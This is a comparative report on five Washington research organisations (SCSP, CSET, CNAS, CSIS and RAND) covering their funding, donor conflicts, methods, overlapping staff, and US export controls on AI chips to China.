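# The Special Competitive Studies Project compared with CSET, CNAS, CSIS and RAND on AI and national security

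## The five organisations and who pays for them

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a research group just outside Washington that advises the US government on artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies, mostly as they affect the rivalry with China. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded it in October 2021 and chairs it. Four older organisations do much of the other work in this field: Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and RAND. Their staff write reports, brief officials and testify before Congress on questions such as which AI chips American companies may sell abroad, how the military should use AI, and whether the companies building the most capable systems need new rules. Several of their donors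 have a large stake in how these questions are decided.

### From the NSCAI to SCSP

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president on what AI meant for national security. Eric Schmidt chaired it. The commission ended its work in October 2021, and on October 5 Schmidt announced a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). SCSP's launch release, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), named a bipartisan board that included Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who had helped lead the commission, and Mac Thornberry, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became chief executive. *Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus*, a critical investigation by the watchdog group Tech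 Transparency Project, counted at least 13 more commission staff who had joined SCSP by the end of 2022. SCSP also took on much of the commission's agenda, but it had no duty to report to Congress.

SCSP modeled itself on a Cold War initiative, the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 with Henry Kissinger in charge. That project brought prominent Americans together to recommend how the country should address its main problems at home and abroad. SCSP credits it with shaping Eisenhower's policies and both parties' 1960 presidential campaigns, and hopes for similar influence. Like the earlier project, SCSP divided its work among panels. Its six panels covered foreign policy, intelligence, defense, the economy, society and future technology. SCSP wants the United States to have won the "techno-economic competition" by 2030. Kissinger endorsed SCSP in its launch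 release.

SCSP's scope was wider than the commission's from the start, and it has kept widening. In October 2026 SCSP was running one commission on robotics in manufacturing and another on quantum technology. Its recent reports cover the spread of American AI abroad, AI in the Army officer corps and public opinion on AI (with the polling firm Gallup), as well as fusion, electric cars and Chinese commercial space companies. Most of this work involves AI. SCSP has a staff of 52, according to the Wikipedia article *Special Competitive Studies Project*.

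### The other four

CSET opened in 2019 as a research centre within Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. It works mostly on AI, with smaller teams on biotechnology and the technical workforce. It had more than 50 full-time staff by 2021, and in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) CSET describes itself as having quickly become the world's largest research organisation on AI policy. Helen Toner, a member of the founding team, became interim executive director in September 2025 and still had that title when the report came out.

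CNAS is an independent nonprofit. The MacArthur Foundation, a past funder, dates CNAS's founding to February 2007. Michèle Flournoy, who now sits on SCSP's board, was one of the two founders. Richard Fontaine became chief executive in 2019. CNAS works on defense and foreign policy broadly, and does its AI work mainly in a program on technology and national security.

CSIS, also a nonprofit, has operated since 1962. John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, became its president in 2000. It covers subjects from energy to global health, so AI is a small part of its work, concentrated in a center named after its donor, the Wadhwani Foundation.

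RAND is the oldest of the five and by far the largest. It grew out of a research project for the Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, became RAND's president in 2022. RAND runs four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), three for the Pentagon and one for the Department of Homeland Security. An FFRDC is a research body that an independent organisation manages under long-term government sponsorship. The sponsor gives it steady work and unusual access to government data, and in return it must stay free of commercial conflicts of interest. AI is one of many fields RAND studies, including health and education.

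### The money compared

| Organisation | Start and legal form | Scale | Largest known sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCSP | 2021; private foundation under a Schmidt fund | No separate total; the fund spent $313 million on all its activities in 2024 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| CSET | 2019; part of Georgetown University | More than $100 million for 2019–2025 | Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving); in 2025, Google.org and Craig Falls |
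| CNAS | 2007; nonprofit | At least $9 million in listed gifts, year to September 2024 | Open Philanthropy, Amazon, Microsoft, Northrop Grumman, foundations and a Pentagon agency, each at $500,000 or more |
| CSIS | 1962; nonprofit | Revenue of $59.8 million, 2024 filing | Foundations, arms makers, oil and technology companies; the US, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments |
| RAND | 1948; nonprofit running four FFRDCs | Revenue of $469.7 million, fiscal 2025 | US federal government, about $334 million (71%) |

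These figures cover different years and measure different things, so they are useful only for order-of-magnitude comparisons. The CSIS revenue comes from Impala's *Center for Strategic and International Studies*, a summary of CSIS's tax filing. The CNAS figure of about $9 million is a minimum, because CNAS lists donors in bands and the total counts each donor in the bands from $50,000 upward at the bottom of their band.

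### A founder's money

The Schmidts pay for SCSP, but the amount is hard to establish. SCSP called itself a private foundation and a subsidiary of the "Schmidt Innovation Fund" in the footer of its launch release. Its executives appear in the tax filings of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, which took in $407 million in 2024 and held assets of $1.59 billion, according to ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*. That fund also supports much else, including scientific research, and the filing data give no separate total for SCSP.

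The pay figures give a rough minimum for SCSP's costs. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2022), which covers 2021, lists Bajraktari as an officer of the fund working 40 hours a week. In 2022 the fund paid six of SCSP's senior people about $2.3 million in total, before benefits. It stopped paying Bajraktari in May 2023, although the 2024 filing still lists him as SCSP's chief executive, with no pay. Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)*, a directory entry, names another Schmidt family organisation, the Schmidt Operating Foundation, as the project's parent. If that is right, some of the costs have probably moved to another set of accounts.

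Companies pay for part of SCSP's public activity. Caroline Haskins reported in the Guardian that Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the military, was the lead sponsor of SCSP's first AI expo, held in Washington in May 2024. The Schmidts are therefore not SCSP's only source of money, although sponsoring a trade show is different from paying for a report.

The complaint against SCSP is that its chairman invests in the technologies it wants the government to promote. Schmidt testified for SCSP before the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in May 2023. His *Witness Disclosure Requirement* lists "numerous investments" and positions as director, officer or adviser at companies including Rebellion Defense, which builds AI for the military, and SandboxAQ, which works on AI and quantum technology. The form did not require him to give the size of any stake. The Tech Transparency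 Project argues that Schmidt has built a network of groups and government fellowships that creates an illusion of consensus behind policies he could profit from. It includes SCSP in that network and cites SCSP's first newsletter, which warned against "national regulation FOMO", the fear of missing out on regulating AI.

Schmidt says that federal grants launched his career, that public service persuaded him the country needed to compete differently, and that he set up SCSP to help. He draws no salary from the fund. On the 2023 form he also declared that neither he nor SCSP had received federal grants or foreign government payments related to the hearing in the previous three years. That declaration covers public money, whereas the watchdog's complaint concerns private holdings. The watchdog shows overlap but identifies no SCSP recommendation that changed to suit one of Schmidt's companies,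 and a man who has spent his life in technology might favor light regulation and heavy public investment even if he owned no shares. Unlike the other four organisations, SCSP has its main donor as its chairman, so the usual promise that donors do not direct the research means little there.

Schmidt's money also goes to other organisations in this comparison. He gave CNAS between $250,000 and $499,999 in the year to September 2024, and CSET between $100,000 and $999,999 in 2025. SandboxAQ is a small donor to CSIS.

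### Philanthropy concerned with AI risk

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a large funder of work on the dangers of advanced AI. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records the January 2019 grant of $55 million over five years that made CSET possible and, unusually, explains the reasons for it at length. The funder thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races, and that the "single-minded pursuit" of superiority could make those dangers worse. It backed Matheny because he had standing in the security world and was, in its view, unusually attentive to such risks. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and lead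 to harmful regulation.

Two more grants followed in 2021, $8 million in January and $38.92 million in August, bringing the total to $101.9 million. CSET's announcement gave a slightly different figure for the second round, an increase of $42 million, and a total of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025.

Open Philanthropy is missing from CSET's 2025 donor list, probably because the list covers only gifts made that year and its large grants are years older, rather than because it broke with CSET. An undated and apparently cumulative list in CSET's *Funding Policy* shows Open Philanthropy as the only donor of $10 million or more, the top band. Its absence in 2025 does suggest that CSET had to find other money as the old grants ran down. CSET's only donors of $1 million or more that year were Google's charitable arm and an individual, Craig Falls.

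Open Philanthropy also funds AI work at CNAS, with reported grants of $5.1 million in 2022 and $8.3 million in June 2025. Tax data in Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc* show that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave CNAS $1.53 million for "AI policy and governance" in 2023, which may be an instalment of the 2022 grant. Open Philanthropy is a minor donor to CSIS, in the $5,000 to $49,999 band. It gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that December. Kindora's *Founders Pledge Inc* lists a further $1 million to RAND in 2025 from Founders Pledge, a charity that channels donations from entrepreneurs. The entry gives no specific purpose for the grant, though the charity also funded several AI safety groups that year.

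The best-known criticism of this funding also comes from Bordelon's reporting. He reported that RAND staff helped draft President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI in the same year that a funder preoccupied with catastrophic risk was paying for RAND's work on the subject. Critics saw a small philanthropic movement steering federal policy toward remote dangers and away from present ones. RAND's publications carry a standard notice that they do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors. CSET responds that it sets its agenda according to policymakers' questions and its own researchers' judgment. Its staff must declare outside interests, which managers review regularly, and may have to withdraw from a project.

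The 2019 grant page indicates that Open Philanthropy influenced CSET by selecting people who already shared its concerns. It gave them years of funding with few conditions and had no need to change their conclusions. It had also written that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. By the time of the 2021 announcement, Dewey Murdick was director and Open Philanthropy had increased its support, which does not look like close control. But a funder that puts $100 million into a new field of policy research still determines which questions the field asks and who is available to staff it.

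### Companies with something to sell

CNAS and CSIS rely much more on business. Northrop Grumman, Microsoft and Amazon each gave CNAS $500,000 or more in the year to September 2024. Google gave at least $250,000, and Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia gave at least $100,000 each. Anduril and Palantir, newer companies that sell AI to the military, were in the next band down. CSIS's *Corporations* lists Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX, General Dynamics, General Atomics, Amazon, the chip company Qualcomm and the Saudi oil company Aramco among the donors of $250,000 or more. Google, Microsoft, Samsung and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, gave between $100,000 and $249,999, and Nvidia and Meta gave between $50,000 and $99,999. CSIS's *Our Donors* dates its current lists to the year that ended in September 2025.

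CSIS's *Foundation and Nonprofit* lists the Wadhwani Foundation among donors of $250,000 or more, the top band. Its founder, Romesh Wadhwani, made his fortune in software and also founded SymphonyAI, which sells AI to businesses. So the donor behind CSIS's AI center has a commercial interest in AI, as Schmidt does, though Wadhwani's is much less discussed.

Arms makers are suspected of profiting from a darker picture of China and from larger orders for military AI. Many chip companies, however, want to keep selling to China. A think tank that takes money from both has donors with opposing interests in export controls, the rules that limit such sales, so its donor list alone will not predict what its researchers recommend.

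CNAS accepts a gift only with a letter stating that it keeps full control over the resulting work. It generally refuses anonymous money and publishes a list of its donors every year. It takes no institutional positions, so authors are responsible for their own conclusions. In *Financial Information*, CSIS promises to publish an annual donor list and to disclose project funding in the resulting publication. The project disclosure is more useful because it lets readers connect a sponsor with a particular report. General support is harder to trace, and it pays the salaries of people who write about the donors' industries.

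There is some evidence of researchers going against their donors' interests. Nvidia, a small donor to CSET, has campaigned against chip controls, but a CSET analyst told CNBC in 2025 that controls on chipmaking machines were holding China back. Three CSET researchers also criticized a proposed moratorium on state AI laws that year, although much of the technology industry wanted it and Google.org was one of the center's two largest donors that year. These cases are evidence against the idea that donors simply buy conclusions, but they can't show whether researchers avoided proposing studies that a sponsor might dislike.

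### Government clients

RAND depends on the government far more than the others do. About $334 million of its $469.7 million revenue in fiscal 2025 came from federal agencies. CSIS spent $2.12 million in federal awards in the year to September 2025, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 400372* (2026). That is around 3 or 4 percent of its revenue, although contracts outside the audit would add to it. CNAS received at least $500,000 from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction, and smaller sums from other parts of the Pentagon.

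Foreign governments also fund CSIS and CNAS. CSIS's *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* lists Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as giving $250,000 or more, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as giving between $100,000 and $249,999. Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips, and the Emirates have been eager to buy American ones, so all three have a direct interest in what CSIS writes about AI hardware. CNAS takes money from the Japanese embassy and Taiwan's office in Washington, and limits foreign-funded work to research and educational activities.

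A government client can choose the questions and take its business elsewhere if it dislikes the answers. FFRDC status is meant to protect against this through long sponsorship, so that one unwelcome report does the organisation less harm. The organisation still depends on the government, however, and one that gets 71 percent of its revenue from federal agencies has more to lose from a hostile administration than one funded by a private endowment.

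In 2026 the Pentagon cut some of its ties with these organisations, though in officers' education and not research contracts. On February 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026) for the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department. It cancelled 93 fellowships for senior officers at 22 institutions, starting with the 2026–27 academic year, but let officers already enrolled finish. CSIS lost four fellowships and CNAS two. Georgetown lost six, but the list names only the university and not CSET. RAND and SCSP are not on the list.

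Parnell (2026) confirmed the order in *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman, Sean Parnell* and accused universities on the list of weakening critical thinking, having significant involvement with adversaries or failing to teach with rigor and realism. He gave no reason specific to CSIS or CNAS. The memo's criteria for replacement institutions include intellectual freedom, few ties to adversaries and "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department". Among the five organisations' funders and clients, the Pentagon is the only one that has put in writing that public disagreement counts against a partner.

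## How they work and the people they share

SCSP says its mission is "to make recommendations" that strengthen American competitiveness, and CNAS also presents itself as a source of advice. Fontaine and Flournoy (2025) promised "bold, pragmatic solutions" in a letter to supporters, *Investing in National Security*. CSET and RAND say they do not advocate for policies. CSIS publications carry a notice that CSIS takes no specific policy positions and that the views are the authors' own, which is close to CNAS's rule.

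These promises still leave room for policy recommendations. CSET lets its researchers assess which actions would promote security, so long as the center itself does not lobby for them. The executive summary of CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2025 study of Chinese military contracts, ends with advice on what the United States "should" do to protect its research and technology. RAND's papers make recommendations too. The organizations differ more in how they set their agendas. SCSP starts with a goal, an American win over China by 2030, and looks for policies that would achieve it. RAND takes most of its questions from clients and grantmakers, and CSET takes many from policymakers.

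### SCSP's private commission

SCSP's most ambitious recent projects are commissions, a format its staff know from the NSCAI. SCSP (2026) announced on March 17 that its National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing has three co-chairs: Ylli Bajraktari and two sitting senators, the Republican Ted Budd and the Democrat Elissa Slotkin. Ten of the 14 other commissioners work for or advise companies and investment firms, including Nvidia, AMD, General Motors and Boston Dynamics, and the other four are from universities. No member represents a union, although training workers is one of the commission's four subjects.

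Congress created the NSCAI, but SCSP leads this similarly named commission and is its only funder, as Martijn Rasser, an SCSP vice president, told Demaitre (2026) in *SCSP launches National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing*. When SCSP launched it, Congress had before it a bill to set up a similar commission by law. *America Needs a National Robotics Strategy* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, describes a congressional commission that could obtain information from any federal agency and would have two years to finish. SCSP's commission can only request information, but it is exempt from the federal law on advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings and public records. The NSCAI had to follow that law.

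SCSP set the commission's four "pillars" at the launch, before the members had produced any findings. They are a national strategy, the workforce, measurable targets for the use of robots, and policies and investment to support American suppliers. The commissioners meet in plenary sessions, at least one on Capitol Hill, and staff from the Congressional Robotics Caucus have a standing invitation to observe. SCSP has also consulted trade associations and regional robotics groups.

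SCSP (2026) released the preliminary report on October 13. Its main finding is that the United States leads in robotics innovation but is not on course to lead in "physical AI", AI that runs machines such as robots and self-driving cars. The report has ten preliminary findings, and the final version is due in March 2027. When Demaitre asked whether the commission would submit its work to a particular government body, Rasser replied that the reports would be public and that SCSP would brief people in government, industry and academia.

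A commission like this can easily learn what robot makers need, and its two senators can take the recommendations straight to Congress. But many of its members' employers would benefit if taxpayers paid for those needs, so it is a poor judge of whether taxpayers should.

SCSP makes more direct requests in its memos to the president. In one, SCSP (2025) called for a Pentagon program office to drive adoption and a "Made in America Robotics Initiative" to build several robot production clusters. Abigail Kukura, an SCSP director, told The Robot Report that the memo grew partly out of a summit SCSP held in October 2024, and that SCSP had spoken to companies, investors, academics and officials. The House Science Committee (2026) cited the memo in the background paper for an April hearing on robotics. The citation is good evidence that congressional staff use SCSP's work, but it does little to show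 that the work changes policy.

SCSP also does more to reach a general audience than a conventional research group would. It runs a large annual expo, and Bajraktari and Rasser host a live technology briefing twice a week. AI Today's *AI for National Prosperity* (2025), the magazine for that year's expo, describes university workshops at which an SCSP adviser tells students that the country needs them to win the competition. SCSP has also made an online AI course for mid-level managers in national security agencies.

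### CSET's contract records

China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to draw on civilian companies and universities. To see whether this was happening, CSET gathered 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA had published between January 2023 and December 2024, and found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one. The researchers then concentrated on 338 repeat winners, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China’s army to rival the US*, and sorted suppliers into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", companies from outside the established defense sector.

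The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts. The established defense suppliers still led, but civilian companies had become a substantial part of the PLA's supply of AI. Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick, two of the CSET researchers, wrote in Foreign Policy that military-civil fusion had gone from aspiration to reality. In CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, McFaul says the range of technologies in the data suggests that the United States has limited ability to constrain China's military modernization. In the same piece, Bresnick warns of momentum toward a "sledgehammer approach" to Chinese institutions "because it's easy".

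The records are better evidence of who sells to the PLA than of Chinese military power. An award notice shows that a unit agreed to buy something, but not that the product arrived, worked or reached soldiers in the field. Secret purchases are presumably missing, and these may include the most important ones. A count of contracts also gives a small software order the same weight as a large weapons program. The researchers focused on repeat winners and set aside about 1,200 organisations with a single award, many of which could well be newcomers.

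The study also can't easily show a trend. CSET's earlier study, from 2021, used 343 notices from eight months of 2020, but those included contracts from state-owned defense companies as well as the PLA, so the larger number in the new study doesn't measure growth. Still, Helen Toner writes in CSET's annual report that the center is using the records to assess what China will do "before they do it". CSET's newer work on what the PLA was seeking to buy fits that description better than a list of past winners does, but a request for a product is only an early step toward a working weapon.

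The study quickly drew attention in Washington. The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive on it, and in October 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, gave the main speech at a CSET conference based partly on it. CSET says the study also informed congressional oversight of chip exports. Although CSET does not advocate, one side of a policy dispute can still use its evidence.

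### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND uses its "Day After AGI" exercises to study a future for which no records exist. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Each exercise gives participants a national security crisis that is also a step toward AGI. Led by a simulated National Security Advisor, they discuss what the crisis means, consider options from their staffs and recommend a course of action to the president.

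*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support.

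Participants first wanted to know whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claim were true. They had no good way to judge either, and they emphasized building the government's ability to do so. To speed up American companies, they often favored more capital investment and looser energy rules, and they suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Participants disagreed about the goal. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to slow China's progress or accelerate America's. Those most worried about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have to bypass the government's normal procedures.

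RAND gave the participants two dramatic claims and no way to verify them, which partly explains why they asked for better means of verification. Six discussions also cannot predict what a real cabinet would do. They are more useful for showing which beliefs lead to which recommendations. The most informative finding is therefore the split over China and safety, where people who faced the same facts gave opposite advice because they ranked two dangers differently.

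### Policy design at CNAS and expert analysis at CSIS

CNAS writes much of its work for officials about to make a decision. Fontaine and Flournoy put *The First 100 Days*, guidance for the incoming Trump administration, first among its products of 2025, and they mention deeper work on AI and drone warfare. CNAS also runs wargames. In the best known, from 2022, participants played out a war over Taiwan for an NBC television program. Such games resemble RAND's exercises in method and have the same weakness, because the designers decide what the players can know and do.

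CSIS relies more on individual experts. In *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) observes that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather forces in one place. He argues that drone swarms could make attack possible again if commanders have a clear concept for using them, and he works through how American forces might do this in Kaliningrad, the South China Sea and the Baltics. In *Tech Edge*, Featherston (2026) argues that the United States must compete across the full range of technologies instead of hoping for a single breakthrough. CSIS also holds public discussions among experts, including a webcast on how the Iran war might end, which aired the day it published Jensen's report.

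### What a reader can check

All of these organisations except CNAS have recently published on robots and AI, which makes their methods easier to compare. SCSP asks a panel made up largely of industry figures what the country needs. CSET's *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026) is a primer for policymakers. CSIS's commentary *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild* argues for leadership in robotics and cites a Morgan Stanley projection of a $5 trillion market for humanoid robots by 2050. A RAND paper examines the danger to national security if robots controlled by advanced AI spread widely. On their own, the SCSP and CSIS pieces would lead an official to think mainly about how to build more robots, while RAND's might lead them to start with how to control them.

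CSET's data work is the easiest to check. For its 2021 study of Chinese military contracts, the center released *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, so an outsider could go through the notices and sort them differently. RAND peer-reviews the reasoning in its research reports before publication, but nobody can rerun a Two Moonshots discussion and expect the same result. Some of RAND's other work is classified, so the public cannot check it. Readers can test the argument in Jensen's report against what is known about drones and geography, without special data.

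SCSP's commission is harder to assess. Its findings rest on the judgment of 17 people, so their quality depends on the commission's deliberations, and a private commission can decide how much of those to disclose. Its membership and reports are public, so a reader can at least compare each recommendation with the interests of the people who made it.

### Shared careers

Six people link the five organisations to each other, and to the NSCAI and Open Philanthropy.

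| Person | Main posts, in rough order |
|---|---|
| Michèle Flournoy | Co-founder of CNAS (2007); under secretary of defense (2009–2012); SCSP's board of advisors |
| Robert Work | Chief executive of CNAS; deputy secretary of defense (2014–2017); vice chair of the NSCAI; SCSP's board of advisors |
| Jason Matheny | Founding director of CSET (2019) and NSCAI commissioner; the Biden White House (2021–2022); president of RAND (from 2022) |
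| Martijn Rasser | CNAS; SCSP vice president (in post by April 2026) |
| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy; CSET's founding team (2019); OpenAI's board (2021–2023); interim head of CSET (from September 2025) |
| Gregory Allen | CNAS; the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center; head of CSIS's AI center |

Some of these ties are current. Flournoy co-signed CNAS's appeal to its supporters in December 2025, while SCSP listed her on its board. Toner investigated a 2017 grant to CNAS while working at Open Philanthropy, and then helped to found CSET with Open Philanthropy's money.

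Former NSCAI staff were still prominent at SCSP four years after its launch. In late 2025, SCSP's staff page described the careers of 24 people, counting Bajraktari but not Schmidt. Fifteen of them had worked for the commission, including the chief operating officer, the chief of staff and the legal director. Kukura, who discussed the robotics memo, had worked at CSIS.

Officials also move between government and these organizations. PJ Maykish left the NSCAI for the National Security Council in 2021, set up its work on technology competition with China and then joined SCSP. Jenilee Keefe Singer, who handles SCSP's relations with the government, was a senior AI adviser at the Commerce Department. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, now advises the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and sits on SCSP's robotics commission. In October 2025 CSET appointed Alan Estevez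 to its new advisory board. As under secretary of commerce he had run the export controls that CSET's researchers study, so he has a personal stake in how those controls are judged.

Some of their people also have ties to AI companies. Toner was one of the OpenAI directors who voted to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, and she left the board soon afterwards. Matheny was a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors, until he stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Richard Fontaine of CNAS joined the same trust in June 2025. These roles give the three an inside view of companies that their organisations write about, but readers of those organisations' work on AI rules should also know about the ties.

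### A closed circle or a small field

Washington may be hearing the same advice several times from people who have worked together. The NSCAI treated AI as a contest with China, and its former staff now run SCSP, which treats robots and quantum computers the same way. Someone who doubts that view will find few colleagues in these careers. The overlap extends to peer review, as John Bansemer of CSET was one of the two reviewers of RAND's robotics paper. He came from outside RAND and his review may have been severe, but he is familiar with its way of thinking.

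The other reading is that few people understand both AI and defense, so the same names are bound to recur, and that these people disagree anyway. There is good evidence that they disagree. CSET's researchers defended state AI laws, whereas SCSP had warned against rushing to regulate. Bresnick distrusts sweeping sanctions. Participants in RAND's exercise could not agree on whether to race China or bargain with it.

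Staff members' overlapping careers seem to influence which questions these organisations ask more than how they answer them. This still matters to a congressional committee that hears from SCSP, CSET and RAND in one morning. The committee can learn from the witnesses' disagreements, but if they all agree that China is the problem to start from, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

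## China and computing power: shared aims and disputed means

All five organisations treat China as America's main rival in AI. SCSP has done so from the beginning. AI Today reports that Henry Kissinger suggested to Eric Schmidt that the Rockefeller project be revived, this time about AI and "the threat from China". RAND's crisis exercise began with a Chinese AGI program, and CSET has examined thousands of the Chinese military's contract notices.

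Their researchers also see compute, the chips and data centers that train and run AI models, as an American strength. CNAS (2023) published an expert's view that an edge in advanced chips was "absolutely essential" for the United States to lead in AI. In CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, Richard Gray and Michael Gary count chips and cloud computing among America's advantages. Google, Microsoft and Amazon alone hold more than half of the world's cloud market. A CSET analyst's comments to CNBC on chipmaking machines also support this view.

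China generates more electricity than the United States. Gray and Gary put its 2023 output at 31.7 percent of the world total, more than double America's. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for CNAS, Egan (2025) warns that permitting rules and a shortage of power could stop American companies from building the data centers and chip factories they need. SCSP published a study of the supply chain for fusion power in December 2025, and participants in RAND's exercise wanted looser energy rules for AI companies. The institutions disagree more about how the United States should use its lead in chips while it lasts.

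### How chip controls work

Egan dates the first US limits on chipmaking equipment for China to 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added limits on advanced AI chips, and it tightened the rules in each of the next three years. Exporters need a license to send China chips above a set performance level. The rules also cover many foreign products that depend on American technology, so a factory in Taiwan cannot freely sell China an equivalent chip.

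The equipment controls are meant to stop China from making its own replacements. They need cooperation from Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of the machinery. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes how the December 2024 rules exempted countries that adopted matching controls. The rules also added 140 Chinese, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean organisations to the US government's list of restricted buyers.

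A chip shortage limits an AI developer both before and after a model is built. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a company with fewer chips trains smaller models or trains less often. It also runs fewer of the experiments that produce better methods. Once a model is ready, every answer uses computing time, so the company can also serve fewer customers.

The controls apply to Chinese companies generally, including civilian ones. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an early analysis of the 2022 rules, says their first aim is to "strangle" China's AI and supercomputing industries. It cites military-civil fusion as the reason. If the army can draw on any Chinese company's AI, banning sales to the army alone achieves little. CSET's later study of military contracts supports the premise.

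Even controls that work perfectly mostly just delay a rival. Egan cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months, so after two years a developer needs about an eighth as much. A company can shorten the delay further by copying published models, or by training its own on a rival's outputs, a method called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed about equally well. Egan thinks this fits the trend and does not show that chips have stopped mattering. She quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said that money had never been the problem but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Liang had an interest in seeing the bans lifted, but his complaint still suggests that DeepSeek was short of chips.

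### Ways around the controls

Chinese companies have found several ways to get computing power anyway. The simplest is to use more of the weaker chips the rules allow. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a review of the Biden years, faults BIS for underestimating this "brute-forcing", which wastes a lot of hardware but works. BIS also relied too much on a limit on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Manufacturers could understate that speed or sell chips whose speed buyers could change later.

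Export controls have limited China's domestic chip production less than intended. They were meant to hold China at about 14 nanometers, but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The processor showed that the controls had failed to hold that threshold, though not that China could make competitive AI chips in large numbers. China has kept spending on its chip industry since then, and Egan puts the state's main chip fund at close to $100 billion.

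Other companies go through intermediaries. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions an accusation that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought banned parts this way. It also describes how iFlyTek, another Chinese AI company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips from third parties. A company that rents access does not have to bring the chips into China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips. Stockpiles also weaken the controls, because chips bought before a ban keep working for years.

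Congress and the administration have both tried to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips through the cloud. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, it would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet. Before the bill became law, BIS issued a rule that restricts the same customers' access by controlling chip shipments. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, since November 19, 2026, a supplier needs a license to ship advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of BIS's measure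 of processing performance, or roughly 760 H200s by Nvidia's published specifications, which is a small cluster by current standards. Data centers that share work over a network count as one.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt. This could be a large gap, since chips that rank videos can also train language models.

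BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, although BIS is responsible for export controls. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary had just accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

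### CNAS's case for selling to everyone else

In her report, Egan makes the fullest case among these organisations for going beyond restrictions. She accepts the controls on China and wants them better enforced, but she thinks a policy that mainly withholds chips will push other countries toward alternative suppliers, and even close allies have begun to call for compute that America does not control. Under her "protect and promote" approach, the United States and its closest allies would keep the most capable data centers and supply partners with somewhat less capable compute, along with useful applications, so that fewer countries feel they need their own frontier systems.

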